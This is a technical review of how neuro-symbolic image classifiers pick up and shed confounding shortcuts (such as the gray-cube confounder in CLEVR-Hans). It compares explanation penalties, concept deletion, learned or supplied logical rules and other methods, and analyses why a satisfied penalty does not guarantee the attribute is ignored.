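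Counting can't be the whole reason, because class 4 requires at least five small objects and class 6 requires three metal cylinders, yet their errors fell by 73% and 62%. Positions may be part of the difficulty. Before the penalty, the relevant entries of class 5 contributed 7.6 to the error. Each entry can contribute at most 1, so the mask must mark about eight or more. Three of these are the shapes of the three spheres, and the others are probably coordinates, which can hardly score high near the edge of the scene where they are zero. That could affect spheres in one half of the image more than cylinders in the other, but nobody seems to have checked.

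Gains in accuracy also don't correspond to reductions in explanation error. In the single runs, class 3 gained the most accuracy on CLEVR-Hans7, but its explanations were among the least improved.

### Why did some errors remain?

One likely cause is the encoder, which sometimes misreads an object. To test this, Stammer and colleagues replaced its output with the true object tables. The penalized model then reached what they call "near-perfect" test accuracy, though they give no figure. They also don't report how an unpenalized model does on the true tables, so it isn't clear how much the penalty contributed.

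Misread objects probably don't account for most of the penalized model's remaining 8.7% error. *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning*, which applies the true class rules to the output of a similar pretrained encoder, gets over 98% of the CLEVR-Hans3 test images right. If the two encoders are about equally good, misreadings cause errors on less than 2% of images when the rule is correct, which is less than a quarter of the penalized model's error rate.

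The perfect validation score is also odd. The same encoder must misread some objects in the validation images too, yet the penalized model made no mistakes there in any of the five runs. One explanation is that it still used gray as a backup. If the encoder records the large cube as small, the model can still recognize class 1 in the validation images from the gray and the large cylinder. In the test images, the cube is usually another color, so the backup fails.

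In this account, fitting the labels works against the penalty, because gray adds a little information when the encoder reads the other attributes unreliably. With the true tables, gray adds nothing to the other attributes, which would explain the near-perfect result. This explanation is inferred from three separate results, and no one has tested it directly. A user who wants a model to ignore an attribute may first have to improve how well the encoder reads the others.

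### The cost of "ignore gray"

In the second experiment, "ignore gray" was the only feedback for CLEVR-Hans3. Stammer and colleagues report two test figures:

| | Class 1 | All three classes |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.98% ± 9.60 | 81.71% ± 3.09 |
| "Ignore gray" | 83.59% ± 8.44 | 83.26% ± 6.46 |

The paper describes the advantage as substantial for class 1 and minor overall. A gain of 31 points in one of three classes should raise the overall figure by about 10 points if the other two classes stay the same, but it rose by only 1.6. Together, the other two classes must have lost most of what class 1 gained.

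Their average accuracy follows from the published figures if the overall figure is the mean of the three class accuracies:

without the penalty: (3 × 81.71 − 52.98) / 2 = 96.1%

with "ignore gray": (3 × 83.26 − 83.59) / 2 = 83.1%

So accuracy on classes 2 and 3 fell by about 13 points on average. These two numbers are inferred and don't appear in the paper. They assume that overall accuracy equals the mean of the class accuracies. This is fairly safe, because the paper calls its figures balanced accuracies, and the two would be equal anyway with 750 test images in each class. They also assume that both columns cover the same five runs.

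With the rule, the average run classified about 230 more images correctly in class 1 and about 195 fewer in the other two classes combined. The net gain of 35 images out of 2,250 is well within the variation between runs, so the experiment doesn't show that the rule improved the model overall.

The rule itself was correct, but there are several possible reasons for the loss:

- The model may simply have answered "class 1" more often. That raises accuracy on class 1 and lowers it on the others, even if the model has learned nothing about cubes.
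- It may have leaned more on the other confounder, the metal of the small sphere in class 2. If class 3 stayed near 100%, class 2 must have fallen to about 66%, not far above the 50% expected from a model that recognizes the class only when the sphere is metal.
- One or two runs may have trained badly. The standard deviation of the overall accuracy doubled, which fits this explanation.

A confusion matrix would help to separate these possibilities, but the paper doesn't include one for this experiment. It also doesn't report the validation accuracy, so the gap between validation and test accuracy is unknown. Anyone could check a single run, because Stammer and colleagues released the code and a trained model for the global rule.

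This is the only experiment here in which the user didn't supply the answer, so its uncertain result matters more than the paper's brief coverage suggests.

### Where the lead over the image network came from

The penalized neuro-symbolic model beat the ordinary image network by 21 points on CLEVR-Hans3. With the object table but no penalty, the model already led by 11.4 points, and the penalty added the other 9.6. On CLEVR-Hans7, the table accounts for 6.5 points of the lead and the penalty for 4.0.

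Stammer and colleagues suggest that the table helps because it makes the relevant features more evident. It also adds information that the image network never had. The encoder learned from labeled CLEVR scenes in which large cubes come in all eight colors, so it could already distinguish "cube" from "gray" before the reasoning module was trained. A fairer comparison would have trained the image network on the same attribute labels first.

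Labels alone may not be enough. In a control, de Olim Gaul and colleagues also trained an encoder on attribute labels, but passed its output to a plain three-layer network instead of a Set Transformer. This model got only 55% of the CLEVR-Hans3 validation images and 53% of the test images right. The plain network's sensitivity to row order probably explains much of the low accuracy. But their ordinary image network also got only 49% of the test images right, compared with 70% for the one in the 2021 paper, so they may not have trained their comparison models very well.

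The two models differ too much for their results to show whether feedback on attributes works better than feedback on pixels. On CLEVR-Hans7, masks improved the image network by 4.8 points, slightly more than attribute feedback improved the neuro-symbolic model. The argument that a mask can't separate a cube's color from its shape doesn't depend on this comparison.

### What else differed between the runs

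Even the comparison between the neuro-symbolic model with and without the penalty doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because the learning rate also differed. According to Stammer and colleagues, the penalized runs started with a learning rate of 0.001 and the others with 0.0001. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the network's internal numbers, so the penalized models could change much more in the same 50 passes through the training data. This might explain why they also did better on the validation images. The paper doesn't include an unpenalized run at the higher rate, which would have shown how much the rate contributes. The "ignore gray" experiment has the same difference in learning rates.

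The penalty was also a hundred times stronger on CLEVR-Hans3 than on CLEVR-Hans7. With no results for other strengths, it is hard to tell how sensitive the method is to this choice.

From each run, Stammer and colleagues kept the version of the model with the lowest loss on the validation images, which contain the confounder. This is realistic, because a user who doesn't know about the shortcut has no clean images to select on. If anything, it probably lowered the test scores, since a version that uses the shortcut well can have a low validation loss. But they don't specify whether the loss included the penalty. If it did, the selection favored versions with good explanations, but only in the penalized runs.

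The simulated user is a bigger problem, because anyone who knew the complete class rules could have a computer apply them directly, as *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* does. On CLEVR-Hans3, this scores over 98%, against 91% for training with the penalty. On CLEVR-Hans7, the penalized model is ahead by one to three points, perhaps because a learned model can adapt to the encoder's mistakes.

The experiments also lacked a control with deliberately wrong feedback, like the irrelevant maps that Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan used. The penalty is unlikely to have worked merely by disturbing training, because the penalized models fit the confounded images better than before, but random masks over the object table would have been an easy way to check.

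### Reruns of the experiment

Two groups have retrained the unpenalized model. De Olim Gaul and colleagues, at Imperial College London, used the pretrained encoder and the original learning rate. They got 98.86% on the validation images of CLEVR-Hans3 and 82.43% on the test images, within a point of the 2021 figures. On their version of CLEVR-Hans7, without class 3, test accuracy was 91.29%. (They report five runs, but the spread is suspiciously small, and for their image network it is exactly zero, so this may amount to less than five independent repetitions.)

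The other rerun, in *Learning by Self-Explaining* (2023), comes from the same group in Darmstadt. The unpenalized model reached 85.96% ± 4.20 on the CLEVR-Hans3 test images. Accuracy without the penalty is therefore less certain than it appears from one paper. But all three results are well below the validation accuracy of about 99%, so it is still clear that a model can use a shortcut even when its inputs are named attributes.

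Nobody outside the original group appears to have published a rerun of the penalized model. Later papers that list the 2021 results next to their own did not necessarily reproduce them. *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning*, for example, copied its comparison figures from the original paper.

*Learning by Self-Explaining* contains the closest thing to a second test of the penalty, with feedback from a program instead of a user. The model proposes explanations, a second module selects the most useful one for each class, and training pulls the model's explanations toward it. Test accuracy rose from 85.96% to 90.90% ± 4.38, although every image given to either module during training contained the confounder. Both versions used the same training settings, so the learning rate can't explain the difference. But with five runs and so much variation, the 4.9-point gain could be due to chance.

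If the gain is real, it supports the idea that training on attribute scores can weaken a shortcut. It also makes the user's contribution harder to judge, because 90.90% is almost the same as the 91.31% that the 2021 model reached with the complete rules. Some of the original improvement may have come from making the explanations within each class more alike, regardless of what they contained.

The 2021 experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's. Training with complete and correct attribute feedback, at a higher learning rate, produced a model that depended less on the confounders. The penalty is the most likely cause, but its separate effect is unknown, as is the overall benefit of a single rule such as "ignore gray". It is also unclear whether a penalty is needed to do this well, since Turan and colleagues trained an unpenalized classifier on the output of a different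 encoder and reached 95.04% on the same test.

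## Can the same concepts remove the shortcut without a penalty?

Once a model has a separate input for "gray", a penalty is only one way to stop it from using the color. A user could also delete that input, or replace the trained reasoning module with logical rules that don't mention gray. Researchers have tried both on CLEVR-Hans, and some of the resulting models have higher test accuracy than the penalized model. But these methods often get help that the penalized model didn't have, so the comparison has to include the information each method was given.

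### Finding concepts without labels

The deletion experiment comes from *Neural Concept Binder*, which learns concepts from unlabeled images. Like Stammer and colleagues' model, it uses Slot Attention to give each object a slot, but it then splits each slot into blocks (16 for CLEVR). The encoder learns by compressing and reconstructing images, and its design encourages each block to hold a single property, such as color.

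At this stage a block is still a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm turns it into concepts by grouping the values the block takes across many images of single objects. The system stores an average and some typical examples for each group. For a new object, it compares each block with the stored examples and assigns the group of the closest one. This reduces an object from 2,048 numbers to at most 16 labels, such as "group 4 in block C".

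The short labels keep most of the information about attributes. A decision tree trained on 2,000 examples predicted the attributes with 97.3% accuracy from the short labels and 98.9% from the full lists of numbers. With only 20 examples, the short labels gave higher accuracy, at 88.6% compared with 79.1%.

The groups have no names, so a person has to look at examples to interpret each one. They also don't match attributes one to one. In a variant of CLEVR-Hans3 whose first class is defined by a large gray cube, the classifier relied on five groups for that class. A person would read one as "large", three as "gray" and one as "red or gray", and none as "cube". To delete gray, a user would have to find all four groups that include it, and deleting the "red or gray" group would also remove some information about red.

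### Deleting "gray"

The experiment used a simplified CLEVR-Hans3 in which a single object decides the class, with gray as the confounder in class 1. Without correction, a Set Transformer given the learned concepts classified 99.22% of the confounded validation images correctly, but only 79.29% of the test images. If it had recognized class 1 only by the color gray and made no other mistakes, its test accuracy would have been about 71%. The roughly 20-point drop from validation to test is therefore about two-thirds of the drop that full reliance on gray would produce.

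*Neural Concept Binder* compares two corrections. The first penalizes the classifier's Integrated Gradients scores for the gray concepts, as in the 2021 paper. The second sets those concepts to zero in every image and retrains the classifier. Both raised test accuracy, and zeroing raised it more. The paper shows the corrected accuracies only in a bar chart, without printing the numbers. It tests the corrections on just one model, and the ranking could easily change with another.

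Still, there is a good reason to expect zeroing to do better. A penalty competes with the classification error, so the outcome depends on its strength λ. An input that is always zero can't contribute to the prediction at all, however well it fits the labels, and there is no λ to choose. (As with "ignore gray", the other color inputs may still give the color away.)

Deletion also does more harm when the user is wrong. *Neural Concept Binder* tested this with Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replace the digits. A program first has to learn which attributes stand for which digit, and one misread picture can make the puzzle unsolvable. With ten example pictures per digit, the program solved 38% of the puzzles using the original concepts. After GPT-4 chose concepts to delete or merge, the program solved only 28%, because GPT-4 described the objects inconsistently and removed useful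 information.

A simulated person did better, raising the figure to 49%. The simulation was a decision tree that had learned from the true attributes which concepts mattered, so the result shows what well-informed deletion can achieve, and real users may know less. The averages are also very uncertain, because each comes from only three runs, with standard deviations of 20 to 37 points.

### When another class needs the attribute

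Gray is a convenient confounder because it is the only color that appears in no CLEVR-Hans7 class rule. Class 3 uses cyan and red, class 4 uses green, brown and purple, and class 7 uses blue and yellow. If the large cube had always been red instead of gray, deleting "red" would have removed the shortcut from class 1 but also part of the rule from class 3.

Metal already causes this problem in class 2, because deleting it to remove the sphere's shortcut would also hide the metal cube that the rule requires.

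A more selective deletion can solve this case. Before the table reaches the classifier, a program could find each row marked "small" and "sphere" and set its material entries to zero. All small spheres would then have the same material entries, while the cubes would keep theirs. This is safe in CLEVR-Hans3 because no class depends on the material of a small sphere, but the encoder must recognize the sphere correctly.

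Deleting the material would stop working if one class required a small metal sphere and another had it only by accident. The user would want to delete the material only in images of the second class, but can't know a new image's class before the model classifies it. A penalty avoids this problem because it acts only during training, when the classes are known, so the user can restrict it to images of one class. It is unclear how well this would work, since the same network still has to use the sphere's material for the other class.

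### Showing the classifier only a few concepts

Deletion requires somebody to name the unwanted concept. Turan and colleagues instead train a network to choose which concepts the classifier may see. Their Neural Concept Verifier keeps the concepts from *Neural Concept Binder* fixed and trains three networks on top of them:

- A helpful selector picks 12 concepts from each image that should lead the classifier to the right class.
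- A hostile selector picks 12 concepts that should lead it to a wrong one.
- The classifier sees only one selection at a time, without knowing which selector made it, and either names a class or declines to answer.

After training, only the helpful selector and the classifier are used. The 12 concepts serve as the explanation, which is complete in the sense that the classifier had no other information about the image.

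Turan and colleagues compared this system with a similar classifier that sees all the concepts, using their versions of CLEVR-Hans with different shares of clean images (images without the shortcut). The table gives the validation-test gap in percentage points, averaged over 20 runs:

| Share of clean images | CLEVR-Hans3, all concepts | CLEVR-Hans3, 12 selected | CLEVR-Hans7, all concepts | CLEVR-Hans7, 12 selected |
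|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.66 | 5.23 | 7.40 | 6.15 |
| 1% | 4.26 | 2.26 | 5.52 | 3.51 |
| 5% | 2.28 | 0.71 | 3.13 | 2.23 |
| 20% | 1.06 | 0.55 | 1.21 | 0.89 |

With no clean images, selecting concepts didn't help on CLEVR-Hans3. Test accuracy was 94.21%, slightly below the 95.04% reached without selection, although the paper's text claims the highest test accuracy in every setting. On CLEVR-Hans7, selection raised test accuracy from 90.69% to 92.23%.

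This fits how the selectors learn. Training rewards the helpful selector when the classifier matches the training label, and choosing "gray" works very well for that in class 1. Nothing in the training penalizes gray for being the wrong reason. Once 1% of the images (105) break the pattern, gray sometimes leads to a wrong answer, which can push the selector toward other concepts. Clean images therefore replace the user's feedback. Collecting them may be easier than correcting explanations, but someone still has to know what a clean image looks like.

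On CLEVR-Hans3, the classifier that saw all the concepts also beat the penalized 2021 model. But on CLEVR-Hans7 the penalized model did better, with 94.96% against 90.69% for the classifier without feedback. The models use different encoders, so it is hard to draw a conclusion from either comparison.

Like the 2021 encoder, this one also had the benefit of pretraining on ordinary CLEVR images, in which color and shape vary independently.

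### Supplying or learning logical rules

The second alternative keeps the object table but replaces the Set Transformer with explicit rules. In *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning*, a person writes the rule for class 1 roughly as "the image contains a large cube and a large cylinder".

For facts about single objects, the system uses the encoder's probabilities directly. Relations between objects need further computation. To judge whether two objects are close together, for example, the system passes the distance between them through a small function with adjustable weights. It then applies the rules to these facts and calculates the probability of each class.

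Its accuracy of over 98% on both the confounded validation images and the clean test images of CLEVR-Hans3 is a useful measure of how well the encoder identifies what is in the scenes. But it doesn't show that a model can avoid a shortcut while learning, because the user supplied the entire answer.

NEUMANN, a 2023 system, learns the rules from labeled images. It starts with very general rules, adds conditions step by step, and trains weights to find the candidate rules that best fit the labels. On CLEVR-Hans3 it recovered the true rule for each class, and none of these rules mentioned gray or the sphere's material. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists NEUMANN's accuracy as 96.67% on the validation images and 97.43% on the test images.

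Training can find the right rule even though the labels fit the gray version just as well, because it searches from general to specific. "A large cube and a large cylinder" needs four attribute conditions, and adding "gray" makes five. The search reaches the four-condition rule first, and the fifth condition doesn't improve the fit. Training therefore favors the shorter rule, which happens to agree with what a user would say.

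That preference works on CLEVR-Hans because the confounder adds a condition to the true rule. It would help much less when the shortcut is the simpler rule. If waterbirds always appear in front of water, "there is water" is shorter than any description of the birds, and the same search would probably choose it. Even in CLEVR-Hans3, the shorter rule "there is a large gray cube" fails only because such cubes also appear by chance in other classes.

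People also help NEUMANN in less obvious ways. They specify which predicates a rule may contain, such as size, color and shape, and they pretrain its encoder on labeled CLEVR scenes. When Peng and colleagues skipped the pretraining, accuracy fell to 67.41% on the validation images and 68.15% on the test images.

The published NEUMANN result is an average over three yes-or-no tasks, one for each class, whereas most other results here come from choosing among three classes. If each task has equal numbers of examples from all three classes, a system that always answers "no" gets 67%, so the version without pretraining may have learned almost nothing.

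### Arguing from stored cases

De Olim Gaul and colleagues replaced the reasoning module with a method that classifies an image by comparing it with stored cases. The method starts with a default class. Any stored case from another class can count as an objection to the default if the new image has all of that case's features, but a more specific case can defeat the objection.

Suppose a new image contains a large cube and a large cylinder, and the default is class 1. One stored case has a large cylinder and belongs to another class, so it counts against the default. A second stored case has both a large cylinder and a large cube and belongs to class 1. It is more specific, so it defeats the first, and the default stands. Cases with a small sphere are ignored because the new image doesn't contain one. A person can follow this whole chain of objections, at least when there are few cases.

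Searching the full training set would be too slow, so the system groups similar images and stores up to 900 representative cases. On CLEVR-Hans3, its accuracy was 75.59% on the confounded validation images and 75.13% on the clean test images. On CLEVR-Hans7 without class 3, the figures were 62.16% and 62.87%.

De Olim Gaul and colleagues take the small gaps as a sign that argumentation learns more general rules. This may be true, but the model misclassifies a quarter of the validation images even with the shortcut available. It is also less accurate on the clean test images than the unpenalized 2021 model, which uses the shortcut but still reached 82.43% when they tested it.

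A restricted vocabulary probably explains part of the small gap. The method can't learn how important a feature is, so it combines attributes into larger features and keeps only some of the combinations. For example, keeping "small metal cube" and "small sphere" preserves the cube's material but removes the sphere's, which is the selective deletion that class 2 requires. Removing these combinations lowered test accuracy from 75.13% to 54.68%, a much larger drop than removing any other component caused.

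The useful combinations here came from tuning. The paper doesn't specify which images the group used to compare settings. If they were clean images, the tuning itself could have led the system to ignore gray.

An earlier argumentation system, which the group used for comparison, learns logical rules instead of storing cases. Its accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 was 66.87% on the validation images and 68.76% on the test images, but it could learn from no more than ten examples per class. On the six-class version of CLEVR-Hans7, its accuracy was about 16% on both sets, no better than guessing.

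### Two agents that look for agreement

*Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (Teoh, Glocker and colleagues, 2025) uses two neural networks that take turns choosing slots from an image. After each choice, both networks predict a class from the slots chosen so far. They stop when they agree and are each more than 70% confident, and the chosen objects form the explanation. The networks cooperate and share a reward for being confident in the right class, whereas earlier work from the same group used adversarial debates.

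The shortcut had a large effect. The best version got 82.00% of the confounded CLEVR-Hans3 images right but only 55.27% of the clean ones, close to the 54% expected from a model that relies fully on the confounders. On CLEVR-Hans7, the same version's accuracy fell from 76.80% on confounded images to 71.00% on clean ones.

Teoh and colleagues partly blame the slots, which mix an object's size, color and shape together instead of listing them separately. This mixing can't be the whole explanation, because a plain classifier that used all the slots scored almost the same on the confounded images (87.90%) as on the clean ones (88.76%).

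Stopping early may matter more. The agents averaged about two slots per image and earned more reward when their confidence rose quickly. In class 1, a single gray cube raises confidence a lot, so the agents have little reason to look for the cylinder. Nobody has tested this explanation, but raising the minimum game length would be an easy way to do so.

In a survey, people rated these explanations 4.3 out of 5 on average for helping them find errors or biases. But an explanation that highlights whole objects, such as a heat map, can't show whether the cube's shape or its color mattered.

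### Rules from multimodal language models

A multimodal language model, which accepts both images and text, can describe a scene without special training on CLEVR. Peng and colleagues combined one with a logic program that searches for rules. Their method works as follows:

1. The language model describes the images as logical facts, such as an object's color or size.
2. It proposes rules that might separate the positive examples from the negative ones.
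3. A program discards the content of these proposals and keeps their form. "Dogs are blue" becomes "something is something".
4. The logic program searches for a rule of that form that fits the facts. If it finds none, the language model checks its facts again.

The third step helps because the model often proposed rules with the right structure but the wrong details. On small CLEVR-Hans tasks, about 98% of the rules it proposed on its own contained an error. The logic program corrected only around 15% of the errors in tasks with a single rule, so one attempt was still unreliable.

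For the full CLEVR-Hans3 test, Peng and colleagues therefore searched for each class's rule many times. They divided 300 images from each class into groups of five, looked for a rule in each group, and used the most frequent of the 60 candidates as the class rule. The language model then compared each test image with the three rules and chose a class.

This gave 88.37% accuracy on the confounded validation images and 81.85% on the clean test images. When the language model classified the images directly, it got 54.76% and 51.60%. When it worked through the steps without the logic program, it got about 35% on both, close to chance.

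Taking the most frequent rule can remove occasional mistakes, but not a pattern that every group shares. The large cube is gray in all 300 images from class 1, so "large gray cube" fits each group as well as "large cube" does. The gap of 6.5 points may come from rules that included the color, though this can't be determined from the accuracies alone. The language model also made mistakes when it applied the rules.

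The model was Qwen-7B, a small model from 2023, so these results are a poor guide to what current multimodal models could do. A stronger model would probably read the scenes better, but it would still need some indication of which regularity the user wants.

Other recent work leaves that question open. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) also uses CLEVR-Hans3 but tests on the confounded validation images, so a program that relies on gray can get a perfect score. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026) replaces the reasoning module with learned look-up tables but tests them on abstract puzzles rather than CLEVR-Hans3.

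### What each method was told

The methods with the highest clean test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 had the complete rules, a suitable preference for short rules, or some clean images. Only the penalty and direct deletion rely on a person naming an irrelevant attribute, and the deletion result comes from an easier data set. A ranking by accuracy would therefore mostly reflect the help each method received.

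| Method | Source of the concepts | What replaces or supplies the user's feedback | Confounded validation | Clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, complete rules | Labeled CLEVR scenes | All relevant attributes of each class | 100.00% | 91.31% |
| Penalty, "ignore gray" | Labeled CLEVR scenes | One irrelevant attribute | Not reported | 83.26% |
| Deleting "gray" (one deciding object) | Unlabeled CLEVR scenes | One irrelevant attribute, found among unnamed groups | 99.22% before correction | 79.29% before correction; higher afterward |
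| Classifier that sees all learned concepts | Unlabeled CLEVR scenes | Nothing beyond pretraining | 98.70% | 95.04% |
| Classifier that sees 12 concepts | Unlabeled CLEVR scenes | A limit on the number of concepts | 99.44% | 94.21% |
| The same, with 1% clean images | Unlabeled CLEVR scenes | 105 images that break the pattern | 99.37% | 97.11% |
| Supplied logical rules | Pretrained encoder | The complete class rules | Above 98% | Above 98% |
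| NEUMANN (three yes-or-no tasks) | Labeled CLEVR scenes | Hand-picked predicates and a preference for general rules | 96.67% | 97.43% |
| Argumentation over stored cases | Labeled scenes | A tuned vocabulary of combined attributes | 75.59% | 75.13% |
| Two cooperating agents | Slots without named attributes | Nothing | 82.00% | 55.27% |
| Language model with a logic program | General pretraining on images and text | Rule forms proposed by the model, and a vote | 88.37% | 81.85% |

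## Does a satisfied penalty show that the model ignores the attribute?

A satisfied penalty does not show that the model ignores the attribute. A penalty of zero means that, according to one explanation method, the entries the user marked to be ignored contributed nothing at the training examples. For example, the model's answer can still change when a cube's color changes, even if the user marked color. The color may affect the answer on other inputs, or the model may infer it from columns that the user didn't mark. A column may also hold something other than what its name suggests.

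### Zero gradient at every training example

Suppose that the score for class 1 depends on c ("cube") and g ("gray") as follows:

F(c, g) = c − 0.8(c − g)²

| Object | Class score | Gradient with respect to "gray" |
|---|---|---|
| Gray cube (in training) | 1 | 0 |
| Neither gray nor a cube (in training) | 0 | 0 |
| Cube of another color | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Gray sphere | −0.8 | −1.6 |

The two attributes always occur together in training, so c equals g and the gradient with respect to g, 1.6(c − g), is zero. The gradient penalty on "gray" is therefore also zero, even though a cube of another color scores only 0.2.

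Integrated Gradients has the same problem here. It follows a straight line from the empty table to the gray cube, and c equals g all along that line. "Gray" gets a score of 0 and "cube" a score of 1. These are the targets a user would set, so the squared-error penalty is zero too.

This function is contrived, but Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, found a similar effect in a trained network. The network had to separate two classes of points in a plane, and a gradient penalty discouraged it from using the vertical coordinate. The boundary between the classes was nearly vertical at every training point but curved elsewhere, so the vertical coordinate still affected the answer. Adding a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights made the whole function smoother, which straightened the boundary.

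Heo and colleagues also analyzed the problem for Gaussian processes, a standard family of random functions. Even with a gradient of zero at every training point, changing the irrelevant input can shift the output, and larger changes can shift it more. The shift is small only if the function is very smooth, which can make the model less accurate.

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so this gap can't arise. This may partly explain why, in *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025), penalties removed a shortcut from linear models but not from neural networks, even though named concepts were available to use instead.

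### Changing the attribute during training

Heo and colleagues propose to fix this by changing the irrelevant input during training and requiring the same answer, as Teso and Kersting do with their counterexamples. In the example, a copy of the gray cube in another color would keep its label but score only 0.2, so the ordinary classification error would push training away from this function.

They tried random noise on the marked inputs, a search for the most damaging change, and a calculation that bounds the output over a range of changes. One test used digits next to a decoy that filled half the picture and revealed the label in training. Another used photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, where the background was the shortcut.

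| Training | Digits with a decoy | Leaves, class with the lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.1% | 54.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% | 68.2% |
| Random noise | 29.5% | 64.5% |
| Search for the worst change | 67.6% | 78.5% |
| Gradient penalty and search | 96.9% | 76.7% |

(For the digits, Heo and colleagues chose their settings on validation images in which the decoy was already misleading. Someone with only confounded images might get worse results.)

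The size of the gradients was a poor guide to these results. On the digits, the typical gradient on the decoy was 0.0023 in the network trained with the gradient penalty and 6.7 in a network trained with the bounds. The second is almost 3,000 times as large, yet the two networks were about equally accurate. The penalty had also shrunk the gradients on the digit itself. The decoy's gradient was 0.26 times the digit's in the penalized network, but only 0.05 times the digit's in the network trained with the bounds. A network can therefore have a small penalty because it responds weakly to everything.

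Random noise probably did badly on the digits because so many pixels predicted the label, and independent noise averages out over many inputs. Heo and colleagues showed this for a linear model with D irrelevant inputs, each equal to the target, and one relevant input equal to the target plus an error of variance 1/K. Training with noise gives the relevant input a weight of K/(D + K). If K is 10, that weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant input but 0.09 with a hundred.

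An object table makes the remedy much easier to apply. A cube has one of eight colors, so a program can try the other seven, changing all of the cube's color entries together. The altered tables go straight to the reasoning module, so the encoder doesn't have to run again. In CLEVR-Hans3, recoloring a large cube never changes the correct class.

### Reading gray from the other seven colors

Because every object has exactly one color, the gray column is redundant:

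gray = 1 − (red + blue + green + brown + purple + cyan + yellow)

Two linear models can use this to give every object the same score:

- Model A: −3 + 3 · cube + 3 · gray
- Model B: 3 · cube − 3 · (red + blue + green + brown + purple + cyan + yellow)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gray cube | 3 | 3 |
| Red cube | 0 | 0 |
| Gray sphere | 0 | 0 |
| Red sphere | −3 | −3 |
| Squared gradient, "gray" column only | 9 | 0 |
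| Squared gradient, all eight color columns | 9 | 63 |

Both models prefer gray by three points, but Model B never uses the gray column, so a penalty on that column alone is zero and setting the column to zero doesn't change the model's scores. Deleting the column this way may even make gray cubes easier to spot, because they become the only ones without a color.

With the gradient penalty, masking the whole color group closes this loophole for linear models. Suppose a model gives gray a weight of a and every other color a weight of a − 3, so that it still prefers gray by three points. The penalty is then

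a² + 7(a − 3)²

This reaches its minimum of 7.875 at a = 2.625. No choice of weights brings it to zero, so the model can satisfy the penalty only if it no longer favors gray.

Masking the group doesn't work as well with Integrated Gradients. When Model B classifies a gray cube, the other seven color entries are zero and so are their scores. For a red cube, "red" gets a score of −3, which becomes 0 because the method keeps only positive scores. In both cases, the explanation for class 1 shows no use of color. The dependence on color could still appear in explanations for images of other classes, if red counts as evidence for those classes.

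The mask should cover only large cubes, so that the model can still use blue and yellow for the third class. Another option is to merge gray with the five colors that no rule in CLEVR-Hans3 mentions, leaving columns for "blue", "yellow" and "other color". A model that required "other color" would still recognize about 75% of class 1 in the test, because six of the eight possible cube colors would qualify, compared with 12.5% for a model that required gray.

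Material is an even simpler case, since it has only two values. Masking "metal" alone achieves little because "rubber" carries exactly the same information.

Stammer and colleagues' "ignore gray" rule left this route open. Accuracy on class 1 still rose to 84%, so the model can't have used it fully, but some of the remaining errors may come from the other color columns. Repeating the experiment with the whole color group masked for large cubes would help settle whether they do.

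A program can also make a prediction independent of an attribute when the model is used. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that a penalty allows trade-offs and can't guarantee the model's behavior on future inputs, whereas an explicit check at prediction time can. For the large gray cube, the program could substitute each of the eight colors and average the eight predictions. The result would be the same whichever color the table recorded.

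Averaging doesn't make the model accurate, though. The earlier logistic model with equal weights gives a gray cube a probability of 0.95 and any other cube 0.50. Averaging gives every cube 0.56, so the model would still need to learn to rely on shape.

### A "cube" score that carries color

All of these remedies work only if color information is confined to the color columns. Suppose the encoder gives gray cubes a "cube" score of 0.95 and other cubes 0.85. Both scores clearly indicate a cube, so the encoder's accuracy on shapes would be perfect. But a reasoning module that receives the exact scores could separate gray cubes from the others with a threshold of 0.9. The color penalty would be zero, and the explanation would attribute the prediction to "cube", which the user approved.

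Researchers call this concept leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) separates two forms:

- Task leakage means that a predicted concept carries more information about the class than the true concept does.
- Inter-concept leakage means that a predicted concept carries extra information about other concepts.

Suppose every scene contains a cube, half of the cubes are gray, and gray marks the class. The true value of "cube" is always 1, so it carries no information about the class. The predicted scores of 0.95 and 0.85 carry one bit, which is enough to identify the class completely. That bit also reveals the color, so here it counts as both kinds of leakage.

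*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns these differences into scores for single concepts and for whole models. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a more practical test. It trains one simple classifier on the true values of the concepts least related to the class, and another on their predicted values. If the second is more accurate, the predicted values must contain information about the class that the true values don't.

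A low leakage score isn't enough to show that a model uses its concepts properly. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared several concept-based models, and one scored almost zero on both kinds of leakage because it predicted the class from the image instead of from its concepts.

Rounding the scores, as Stammer and colleagues did, removes the difference between 0.95 and 0.85. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* also uses yes-or-no concepts to avoid leakage. But the encoder's mistakes can still reveal color. If the encoder recognizes every gray cube but mistakes some red cubes for cylinders, a rounded "cube" entry is weak evidence that the object is gray.

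### Correct labels from the wrong concepts

A column can also have the wrong meaning altogether. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case in which a model predicts the right labels and obeys the rules while attaching the wrong meanings to its concepts. In one example, a car must stop for pedestrians and red lights. A model that labels pedestrians as red lights still stops every time, but the mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses its concepts in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency.

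CLEVR-Hans3 allows a similar mistake. An encoder that learns only from class labels and the true class rules could swap the names "cube" and "cylinder" for large objects and still reach perfect accuracy, even on the clean test images. The first class needs one of each, so its labels stay correct. The second class involves only small objects and the third only spheres, so the swap doesn't affect them.

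The swap would matter once a user gave feedback. For "ignore the color of large cubes", the program would look up the rows marked "large" and "cube", which now describe cylinders. If the reasoning module were learning its own rule, the penalty would apply to the cylinder's color, and the module could still use the cube's color as a shortcut.

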